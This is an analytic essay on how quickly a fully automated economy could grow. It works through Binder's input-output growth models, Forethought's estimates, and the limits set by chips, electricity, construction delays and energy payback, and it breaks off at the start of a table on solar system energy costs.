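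Those 8 million robots would need 16 times the present supply of planetary reducers, and more complex designs would need even more precision gears. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first Optimus production lines in a former car building, and Elon Musk called the robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing" in the company's history, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

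American and European carmakers would also depend on China for parts. Xataka reports that China supplies up to 90% of the permanent magnets for robots' rotary actuators, and that Optimus would cost almost three times as much without Chinese components.

During the Second World War, governments could order carmakers to build tanks. Without such orders, a company would convert a plant only if it expected to earn more from robots than from cars. Once carmakers have converted all the plants they can spare, further growth in robot output depends on how fast the industry can build new plants.

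## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

A plant that makes robots needs steel, machine tools and electricity, and the industries that supply these need plants of their own. How fast an automated industry could grow therefore depends on how long the whole set of industries would take to reproduce itself.

### Why growth is slow today

A workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes gains little from buying ten more lathes, because nobody is free to run them. The same is true of whole economies. In a common textbook formula, where capital earns a third of all income, doubling every machine and building without adding workers raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26), so investment on that scale would not pay. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

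If factories could build robot machinists as well as lathes, an investor could buy both, and doubling both would double output. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could produce new machines worth as much as themselves.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an automated economy makes only one product, a machine that can build copies of itself. The stock of machines is worth 1.5 years of net output, meaning output minus the materials used up in making it, and 6% of the stock wears out each year. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows at

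g = 1/1.5 − 0.06 = 0.61 a year

and doubles in 1.1 years (0.69 / 0.61). If they reinvested only a fifth of net output, growth would fall to 0.2/1.5 − 0.06, or 0.07 a year, and a doubling would take more than nine years.

### Many industries at once

Real industries differ in how much capital they need and in what they buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief began recording these purchases in input-output tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can expand if it reinvests all its output. This is now called the Von Neumann growth rate.

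The calculation starts from an accounting identity, in which everything the industries produce goes to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x is a list of each industry's yearly output, in dollars.
- Ax is what the industries use up in production. One entry of the table A gives the dollars of steel that go into a dollar of cars.
- Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment and buildings.
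- B gives the capital each industry must hold for each dollar of yearly output, such as the value of a carmaker's presses. An economy growing at rate g must add gBx of new capital every year.

Households and exports get nothing, because the aim is to find the maximum. Moving the first two terms to the left gives (I − A − D)x = gBx, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. The left side is now each industry's surplus. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (I − A − D) and dividing by g gives

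(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

The matrix on the left multiplies every entry of x by the same number, 1/g. This makes x an eigenvector of the matrix and 1/g its eigenvalue.

Two industries are few enough to solve by hand. The numbers below are again illustrative, and the first two rows combine A and D.

| For each dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.20 |
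| Machinery used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Materials held as capital (buildings) | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| Machinery held as capital | $0.40 | $0.80 |

Call the output of materials m and the output of machinery k. After subtracting what the industries use up, the surplus of each good must equal the new capital made from it:

0.8m − 0.2k = g(0.6m + 0.1k)

−0.2m + 0.6k = g(0.4m + 0.8k)

Three times the first equation plus the second gives 2.2m = g(2.2m + 1.1k). The first plus four times the second gives 2.2k = g(2.2m + 3.3k). Dividing both by 2.2 leaves

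m = g(m + 0.5k)

k = g(m + 1.5k)

These steps give the same result as using the inverse matrix, so the coefficients now include indirect needs. Adding a dollar a year of machinery capacity takes $0.50 of materials and $1.50 of machinery in total, including everything used up in the process.

If μ is 1/g, the first equation gives k = 2(μ − 1)m. Substituting this into the second gives 2μ² − 5μ + 2 = 0, so μ is 2 or 0.5. A value of 0.5 would make k = −m, which would require one industry to produce a negative amount, so μ must be 2 and k = 2m. The economy therefore makes twice as much machinery as materials, grows at 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years.

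No other mix of materials and machinery can grow faster. Adding a dollar a year of capacity takes $2 of output in either industry. The materials industry needs $1 of materials and $1 of machinery, while the machinery industry needs $0.50 of materials and $1.50 of machinery. Yearly growth therefore can't exceed half of output. A poor mix grows more slowly. If the economy started with equal amounts of both goods, it would run short of machinery and could expand both industries at only 0.33 a year, with more than half its surplus materials left over.

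A computer can do the same algebra for hundreds of industries. If the industries all depend on one another, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one solution has positive output in every industry, and that it has the largest eigenvalue. The theorem also guarantees a set of prices at which extra capacity costs the same in every industry, as in the example, so no other mix of industries can grow faster.

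### Results from the American tables

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to official American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which divide the economy into 398 industries. It adds public roads, water systems and power networks to private capital, raising total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the economy would grow at 0.61 a year, doubling in 1.1 years. The one-product example gives the same rate only because of the numbers chosen for it.

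Labour would not be free, so he added two industries, one making robot bodies and one running data centres. For every dollar an industry now pays in manual wages, it would hold about $0.10 worth of robots, and for every dollar it pays in wages of any kind, a data centre would hold about $0.05 worth of computing equipment. These amounts are small because a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. The growth rate falls only to 0.56 per year. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.33 and output would double in 2.1 years.

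The number of hours the plants run matters more than this. A factory that runs day and night needs less capital per dollar of output, so its capital pays for itself sooner. The table shows growth per year, with each row adding a cost to those above it. The last column assumes that nothing ever stops for maintenance, so no real economy could quite reach the growth rates in it.

| | Current operation | Wartime-style operation, day and night | Every hour of the week |
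|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing priced in | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer minerals and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and installation | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Before consumption, it would then grow at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling every 9 to 14 months. This assumes that robots run factories far more intensively than people do. At today's hours, with the other assumptions unchanged, growth would be 0.45 a year and the doubling time a year and a half.

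The last row comes from the Ramsey model, a standard economic model of saving, in which growth is (g − ρ)/θ. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. When ρ is small, the best share of output to reinvest is about 1/θ. Estimates of θ mostly run from 1 to 2, so the share could be anything from half to nearly everything. Binder thinks competition would push the share up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

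In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, construction almost 20% instead of 5%, and primary metals 7% instead of 0.6%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, which is why the cost of replacing workers has so little effect in the model. These shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal.

### How far to trust the numbers

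Binder published the series himself, without journal peer review. He wrote the appendices on the method and data sources largely with AI help. In May 2026 he recalibrated the robot and computing industries, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The underlying tables are public, so other researchers could rebuild the central result, which would test it better than his own checks did.

One of Binder's checks used coarser tables for 18 rich countries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies' accounts inflate output, and Britain, whose capital data look faulty. The free-labour rates for the rest range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American figure in that data. This makes it unlikely that the American statistics are unusual, but the check can't reveal a fault in the method. Binder told a reader that he had found no reliable data for China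 but expected it to grow somewhat faster.

Computing could plausibly cost even more than in the case where it is ten times as expensive. If matching the brain takes as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, and chips achieve only 5% of their rated speed, replacing a worker would take about 38 times as many servers as Binder assumes, and growth would fall below 0.33. The estimate from GPT-5's actual work is much lower and would imply faster growth.

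Combining several pessimistic assumptions lowers growth at current operation from 0.56 (second row of the table) to 0.23 (last row). If the same costs reduced the 0.33 growth rate by the same proportion, growth would be about 0.14 a year, and output would double in roughly five years. That is much slower than the headline figure but still much faster than the present American economy, which takes decades to double. Once machines can do all the work, growth seems unlikely to fall to its usual rate even if the cost estimates are wrong.

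### Two estimates from Forethought

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time in Forethought's research note using much simpler arithmetic. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

In one estimate, Davidson and Hadshar compare a factory's capital with the value it adds each year. American manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Wages make up very roughly half of costs, and robots should cost less. Factories could also run at night. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that expert AI management would cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

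Two years is a payback time. If the factories used new capital as soon as they made it, the stock would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years even before any gain from AI, though wear would lengthen that a little. But these figures cover only manufacturing. Growing factories also need more mines and power plants, and power plants require far more capital per dollar of output. Binder's tables include those suppliers, so they give a sounder estimate than the manufacturing ratio.

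Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They consider that too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose the manufacturer spreads a factory's cost over ten years of output. If the number of robots doubles every year, the industry must pay for a new set of factories in one year, so the factory's contribution to the cost of a robot rises tenfold. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, but cheaper AI labour shortens it to about one year. They put less weight on this estimate than on the manufacturing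 ratio.

Both estimates are rough, and the note is inconsistent about the result. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix gives "a few years", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Binder and Forethought did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the manufacturing ratio, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. A reader of the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* mentions a separate, much cruder estimate that a workshop still staffed by people could duplicate its own equipment in about a year. All these estimates divide the value of machines by what the machines produce, so they would share any error in that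 approach.

### Why most economists forecast far less

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's widely quoted estimate that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder says this estimate essentially assumes that AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level. An economist who expects AI to automate only a limited set of tasks can accept all of Binder's arithmetic and still forecast slow growth. Binder acknowledges this, and writes that such a forecast is in effect a prediction that full automation won't happen, which may be right.

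Economists have historical reasons to expect automation to arrive piece by piece. Jones and Tonetti divide American production into tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. Across sectors, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines help little while people still do the other tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links.

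This evidence suggests that growth will be slow while automation remains partial, and that automating the last tasks would speed it up a great deal by removing the weak links. Economists and Binder therefore disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and when, which an input-output table can't show.

Binder and the economists also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, whereas economists forecast GDP, which weights each product by what people spend on it. The economist Phil Trammell remarks in Epoch AI's interview *Economics of AI* that real GDP is not a quantity at all. Suppose people always spend a fifth of their money on goods and the rest on services whose output cannot expand. If the output of goods rose tenfold, real GDP would rise by only 58% (10^0.2 = 1.58). A forecast of modest GDP growth could therefore in principle be correct even during an industrial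 explosion, but physical output would still matter for comparing two countries' capacity to make weapons.

Another reason for caution is that growth models simplify the economy in ways that may work in normal times but fail outside them. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one participant raises this doubt. His opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, answers that growth has sped up before, as in the industrial revolution about 200 years ago. So large accelerations are possible, but the earlier ones took generations. The doubt also applies to input-output tables. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years in an economy that had changed only moderately, while Binder's calculation extends today's methods to an economy with 16 times the present share of machinery.

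### Tasks that resist automation

If people must still do one task in 20, Binder thinks 20-fold growth is possible before labour runs short. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take about four to five years at his rates, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. He also points out that many of the jobs that are hardest to automate, such as babysitting and singing, don't affect the calculation because an economy that makes machines doesn't need them. It can keep growing even if people still do those jobs and the price of such services rises sharply.

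But the remaining tasks could be concentrated in one essential industry. If only a few thousand engineers could bring a new chip fab up to a good yield, freeing millions of office workers would not help until some of them had trained for years. The tables would not show this shortage, because they record what an industry pays for labour, not how rare the skills are.

### A chip bottleneck inside a broad industry

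Chips are the most likely place for a hidden shortage. When a reader raised this possibility, Binder conceded that he had not investigated it in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

His method could hide one. Official capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 industries is given the ratio of capital to output for its broad group. A leading chip fab is assigned the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, and the making of ASML's lithography machines is assigned the ratio for machinery. The model also has no foreign trade, so it treats imported chips and chip-making tools as if American industry made them by its usual methods.

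Growth would continue despite a tenfold rise in the price of robots and computing, but chip output may be unable to double every year no matter how much is spent. With fixed production methods, every industry must grow at the same rate, so one slow industry, however small, would eventually hold back the rest.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that over the next two or three years AGI would raise the growth of advanced chip production only from 14% a year to 17% or 18%, which means doubling in a little over four years. The post, written by someone who has spent more than three years building AI for fabs, calls this figure a guess. It applies to the first years after AGI, when people would still have built most of the fabs.

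Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, see skilled labour as the constraint. They conclude that the chips made by 2034 are unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total. This limit is too high to support the objection, because at Carlsmith's central figure a billion AI workers would perform about 7 × 10^30 operations a year, less than a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

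Binder partly answers this question in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he gives each industry its own building time and adds a start-up period for those that take long to commission, including chip fabs. He gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 when he uses only two average delays. But he assumes that AI removes all regulatory waiting, builds as fast as the best current projects and starts up new plants about three times as fast as people do. It is uncertain whether AI could start up a chip fab that quickly.

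A chip shortage might also come late. The existing stock of chips could already run millions of AI workers, and another reader suggested that manufacturers could expand output of older, simpler chips more easily than that of the most advanced ones. The reader who raised the objection accepted that chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling, when the economy would be 16 times its starting size.

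### Regulation, slow adoption and demand

Binder expects slow adoption to cause a delay of a few years at most. He argues that AI workers would enter the economy more like skilled immigrants than like the railways, because an employer could give them existing jobs. This argument is more convincing for office work than for factories, where someone must first install the robots.

He thinks regulation would also slow deployment, but that no government could stop it for long because the industry would move somewhere that allowed it. xAI may have put the turbines for its Memphis site in Mississippi to get permits faster, which lends this some support. But a whole economy is harder to move than a power plant. A permissive country would need its own chip fabs, refineries and mines, or would have to buy from countries that might refuse to sell. Only a few countries could build the full supply chain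 soon, and if they agreed on limits, others would need a long time to catch up.

Another reader asked Binder who would buy all the output, since a person has little use for a new car every other day. This objection seems weak for the first several doublings, because Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Other readers suggested that beyond that point the buyers might be governments in an arms race, or anyone with a project large enough to absorb the output. Growth would then depend on political choices, which production tables don't include.

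### Possible and likely

The writer Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder in September 2026, is right that Binder's analyses are of very little help in judging how likely an industrial explosion is. Binder derives the growth rate by assuming that AI can do every task in making machines, that the necessary research is finished, and that owners choose to reinvest, but does not assign probabilities to these assumptions.

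Under those assumptions, his result makes it hard to argue that growth would be slow because machines take too long to reproduce their own value. But the rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas machinery now makes up about 1% of American output.

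## Why the first doubling would take years

An economy that doubled every year or so would need far more heavy industry than the United States now has. In the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, metal products, electronics and motor vehicles each rise from 1% or 2% of American output to about 6%, and machinery rises much further. Most of today's economy serves households, and buildings such as shopping centres can't be used to make steel. At first, today's few toolmakers would have to equip all the new factories, including those that make machine tools.

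### Growing from a small start

Suppose investors use part of an ordinary economy's output to build a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Let Y be the ordinary economy's yearly output, s the share that goes to the automated sector, and K the value of that sector's capital. If the capital reproduces itself at rate g, then

dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, after t years the sector has

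K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

It needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so it matches the ordinary economy when K reaches vY. Total output has then doubled, provided the ordinary economy has stayed the same size. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

Americans invest about 13% of GDP in buildings, equipment and housing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes this as a rough upper limit on s, the share of GDP diverted to the automated sector, because most other output would be useless to that sector. At that limit, with g at 0.6 and v at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of GDP, it would take 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.

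| Share of GDP diverted | Years to double at g = 0.6 | Years to double at g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 23 |

Cutting investment 130-fold adds only eight years because the automated sector grows exponentially. Halving the investment means the sector must double about one more time, which takes 1.2 years at a growth rate of 0.6 per year, and a 130-fold cut is about seven halvings. Halving the growth rate matters much more because every doubling then takes twice as long.

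One-thousandth of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre with its chips. The four largest technology companies plan capital spending of about 2.3% of GDP for 2026. At that rate, the first doubling would take a little over seven years. If full automation were possible, a few rich companies could therefore start the process without a national programme.

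The formula is optimistic in two ways. If the automated sector took all 13%, nothing would be left to replace the ordinary economy's worn-out buildings and machines, so that economy would shrink. The formula also assumes that investors can buy whatever the new sector needs, but toolmakers may be sold out.

### Why electricity comes last

Binder's larger model deals with the second problem by tracking 71 industries separately. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. The planner can invest only the output left after supplying factories, replacing worn-out capital and keeping households at today's level of consumption.

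Over a long enough period, the planner's early choices would be nearly the same whether the goal was more electricity, more shoes or anything else. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long journey does best to head for the motorway first and leave it only near the destination. Similarly, the planner does best to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries and leave it only near the end of the period.

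Machinery and basic metals double within months in this model, since both are so small today that a modest share of national investment can double them. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the industries essential to growth, because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy.

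| Years until utilities' output reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing priced in, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing priced in, day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With plants running day and night, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries, and growth is close to its steady rate.

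Dismantling existing assets for parts would help little. American fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, but most of them are houses, shops, offices and hospitals. People still need most of those buildings, and a house contains little that a factory can use. When Binder let the planner demolish buildings and reuse their components, electricity doubled at most a few months sooner, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the value. Converting a car plant to make robots could save years in the robot industry, but it would not supply any power.

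The same model has about 20 million robots in service by year four and hundreds of millions by year eight, at $30,000 each and with factories running day and night. Binder finds this broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoids three years after demand surges. Their safer estimate is that factories would then be making 1.5 to 3 million a year. If output doubled during the fourth year, factories would have made roughly 4 to 9 million robots in total, or 14 to 29 million if the starting rate were 5 to 10 million a year.

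Only the higher estimate reaches Binder's 20 million, and it covers the whole world, while his model covers only the United States. The model's early robot numbers therefore look high. Slower robot production would delay the build-out less if people could do the work in the meantime.

### Waiting for the buildings

All these times assume that a new factory starts work as soon as investors pay for it. In reality steel and concrete sit in an unfinished building, producing nothing, while the rest of the economy grows. Capital that enters service today comes from the smaller economy of L years ago, where L is the delay. If r is the growth rate without delays, the steady rate becomes approximately

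g = r e^(−gL)

With r at 0.79 and a delay of half a year, g is 0.59, very close to the 0.58 that *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds with the full tables. A one-year delay would lower it to 0.49. Delays reduce growth more when growth would otherwise be fast. An economy that could grow at 2 a year without delays would grow at only 1.13 with a half-year delay, so better production methods would raise growth less than expected unless builders also worked faster.

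The delay that matters is the average time materials wait before the factory is finished, which is roughly half the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so the average is three months. Factories today usually take one to two years to build, so the average wait is six months to a year. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to finish in three to six months.

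A delay lengthens the first doubling by several times its own length, because it occurs at several points in the chain from machine tools to turbines to power stations. A half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the 2.4 years that electricity would otherwise take to double, and a one-year delay adds 3.2 years.

The doubling time also depends on how much the economy consumes. If household consumption stayed at today's level, investment would take more than 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he also ran the model with limits on investment. The table shows how many years electricity output would take to double, and in brackets to quadruple, if plants ran day and night.

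| Limit on the share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest modelled | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Investing more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes from these results that electricity would most plausibly double in four to five years.

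That conclusion depends heavily on factories working through the night from the start. If they kept today's hours, electricity would take 4.3 years to double even without any delay. If a half-year delay added the same 1.7 years as before, doubling would take six years.

### AI managers and human workers

People would have to work those first night shifts because few robots would be available. So the early boom might draw more people into factories, as Binder expects, while investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

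AI could also help human workers produce more. In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour might raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers moving to manual jobs, which gives 12, and round down to ten. They say they are uncertain about all three factors.

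The factor for better workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. A worker three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in another. If performance follows a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is that good. AI would have to bring everyone else up to that level by telling them what to do, but some of the best workers' advantage surely comes from strength or long practice. Davidson and Hadshar also allow for AI finding better methods than any worker now uses, which could make up some of the difference.

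Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, according to the papers the note cites. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because good advice can't quickly make up for poor equipment. But better equipment probably explains part of the productivity gap even at that level, as do better workers, whom the first factor already counts.

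Doubling the number of manual workers would double output only if the new workers had machines to use. In the textbook formula where capital earns a third of all income, doubling labour alone raises output by 59% (2^(2/3) = 1.59). Adding night shifts would raise output by more, since they use machines that now stand idle.

The lower figures multiply to a little over four (1.6 × 1.7 × 1.59) and the higher ones to about 14 (1.9 × 3.7 × 2). Even a fourfold rise would be hard across the whole economy, because four times as many cars need nearly four times as much steel. A tenfold rise may be possible in the work people can do, but materials and electricity would limit output long before that. The gains would probably be most useful on building sites, where good instructions could help inexperienced people do work that would otherwise wait for skilled builders.

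### How fast past build-outs went

During the Second World War, American fighter production doubled about every eight months. The country already had large factories that could switch from civilian goods to weapons. This supports the model's prediction that small industries can double within months when the rest of the economy shifts resources to them.

Electricity generation grew much more slowly. American output rose by a little over half between 1940 and 1944, a pace that would double it in around six years. China's output doubled between about 2000 and 2006, during one of the fastest industrial expansions in history. Both countries relied on human workers, who need sleep and training, so a robot workforce might well double output in less than six years. Still, the model's four to five years would be faster than either build-out.

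Doubling US electricity supply in four years would also mean building almost one and a half times as fast as China did in 2024. The United States uses about 500 GW on average, so it would have to add 125 GW of average output a year. The capacity that China added in 2024 supplies perhaps 86 GW on average.

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, built in 168 days, is the best evidence for short building times. It shows that a company can build a large factory in half a year when it already knows what equipment it wants and other firms can supply it. But a car plant is much simpler to start up than a chip fab, and it buys its electricity from existing power stations. At 50% investment and with ordinary construction times of one to two years, the first doubling of electricity would take 4.3 to 5.8 years, even with plants running day and night.

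### Permits, builders, trade and politics

Binder's delays cover construction and installation but leave out the years that American developers now spend on permits and grid studies. If permits and studies raised the average delay to two years, and the first doubling kept lengthening at the same rate, electricity would take almost nine years to double. That is probably too pessimistic, because a power company can apply for permits before it buys any steel, and a government in a hurry could approve hundreds of plants at once, but keeping today's procedures could easily add several years.

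The model also starts with a mature automated economy, in which robots already know how to build. Real investors would need time to redirect their money, and the first automated construction crews would be slow while they learned. Construction has to roughly quadruple its share of output, so a shortage of builders could hold up every other industry. Binder acknowledges these omissions but points to another that could shorten the first doubling. By the time AI can do all the work, the economy may already have shifted towards automation and capital goods, which would leave less to rebuild. The current data-centre boom is a small step in that direction, though it also uses electricians and transformers that new factories would need.

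Trade could shorten or lengthen the transition. In the model, net exports stay at today's level and American industry supplies all the extra machinery. Importing machine tools and transformers would relieve some of the first shortages, as long as foreign suppliers had spare capacity and their governments allowed the sales. China's restrictions on rare earths have shown how quickly such supplies can stop. A country that began with more heavy industry would have less rebuilding to do, so its first doubling might come sooner than America's.

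The planner in the model protects households, but a market would not do so automatically. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors outbid other buyers. New York and Texas halted data-centre approvals in 2026 during a far smaller build-out, so a boom that also raised the price of cars and houses could meet strong resistance. Governments could use the profits to compensate people, but most of the profits would come after prices had risen.

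A planner also sees years ahead, whereas companies have to guess. The memory shortage of 2026 followed one wrong guess. Better forecasts from AI might prevent some of these mistakes. However, a reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* points out that prices reveal what people and companies privately want or know, and even a very capable AI might be unable to find this out any other way.

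Rivalry between states could push investment up, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that a military race would produce very high savings rates. Binder warns that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The advantage would be much smaller at first, because after two years the leader would not yet have doubled its electricity supply. But its machinery output could already be several times larger, so a government that watched only the power grid might notice the change too late.

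## Physical limits on growth on Earth

After its first few doublings, an automated economy would have roughly the right mix of industries and could keep growing until it met a physical limit. Energy could limit how fast it doubles, because building power plants takes energy, and how large it becomes, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it needs to produce as much energy as its builders used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day pays back in ten days. If the owners of a million such panels spent all the output on making more, they would add a tenth to their stock each day. For any payback time T, growth can't exceed

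g = 1/T

An economy can't outgrow its energy supply for long unless it keeps finding ways to use less energy for each unit of output, so a limit on how fast the energy supply can grow also limits everything else. Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make their panels. At that rate, even if all their output went into making more panels, the energy supply could grow by at most 100% a year, compounded continuously, which means doubling about every eight months. Any energy that goes to other uses makes growth slower.

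Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year, with plants running day and night, assumes that the economy burns fossil fuels as America does now. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also gives rates for other energy supplies, using expected 2030 costs for solar and nuclear power:

| Energy supply | Highest growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas costs five times higher | 0.58 | 14 months |
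| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Fossil fuels allow the fastest growth, but not for long. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. A reader pointed out that factories can already turn coal and gas into oil, which would ease the oil shortage but wouldn't help the climate.

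The solar figure is too high. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of batteries would not make solar power reliable. Adding more batteries would raise the capital needed for each unit of electricity and slow growth.

### Redesigning existing methods

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital would be the scarce input. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder recalculates growth for production suited to those conditions, limited to methods whose technology industry has already used.

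The change Binder trusts most is removing what factories provide only for people, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, after allowing for construction delays. Better management adds a little. The best tenth of plants get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

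Equipment could also be made cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubled every year, a machine that lasted 30 years would still be running when output was a billion times larger (2^30). What it produced in its later years would be negligible by comparison, so paying extra for durability would waste capital. Finally, Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace, which would make it worth using more labour and fewer labour-saving machines. Together, the four changes give growth of 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

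Some old production methods would suit robots better than new ones. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers uses less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and he could compare 97 products across at least some of them. He then used a computer to choose the cheapest method for each product from five different years. Combined with most of the other changes, this raises growth to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. The comparison is weak for many of the products because it relies on inflation-adjusted dollar values. When he used only products measured in physical units and removed the human facilities, growth was 1.12.

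Binder's central range for growth is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, and he doubts that existing production methods could support much faster growth. But he did not recalculate the effects of running out of fuel. In a related calculation without delays or the other changes, an economy without human facilities grows at 1.15 a year on today's energy mix and 0.48 a year on ordinary solar farms. The solar industry would need 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as its own expansion used, which would limit its growth to 0.64 a year. An economy would therefore need a better power system before it could give up fossil fuels and still grow quickly.

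### A solar system built to last one year

Manufacturers design solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of a panel's mass is there to help it survive that long. If the number of panels doubled every few weeks, a panel would be useful even if it lasted only a year. Binder used an AI model to help design a complete power system around a one-year lifetime.

His panel is a plastic film with no glass or frame, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well even when very thin. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper.

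A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. A solar panel with 25% efficiency turns this into 50 watts of electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring reduce that by a fifth, to 40 watts. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 megajoules, which the panel generates in about 28 hours (4.1 million joules / 40 watts).

It takes much longer to recover the energy used to build the rest of the system. The table shows the energy needed for each watt of steady power delivered 1,000 km away.

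| Part of the system | Energy to build (megajoules per watt) | Days to pay back |
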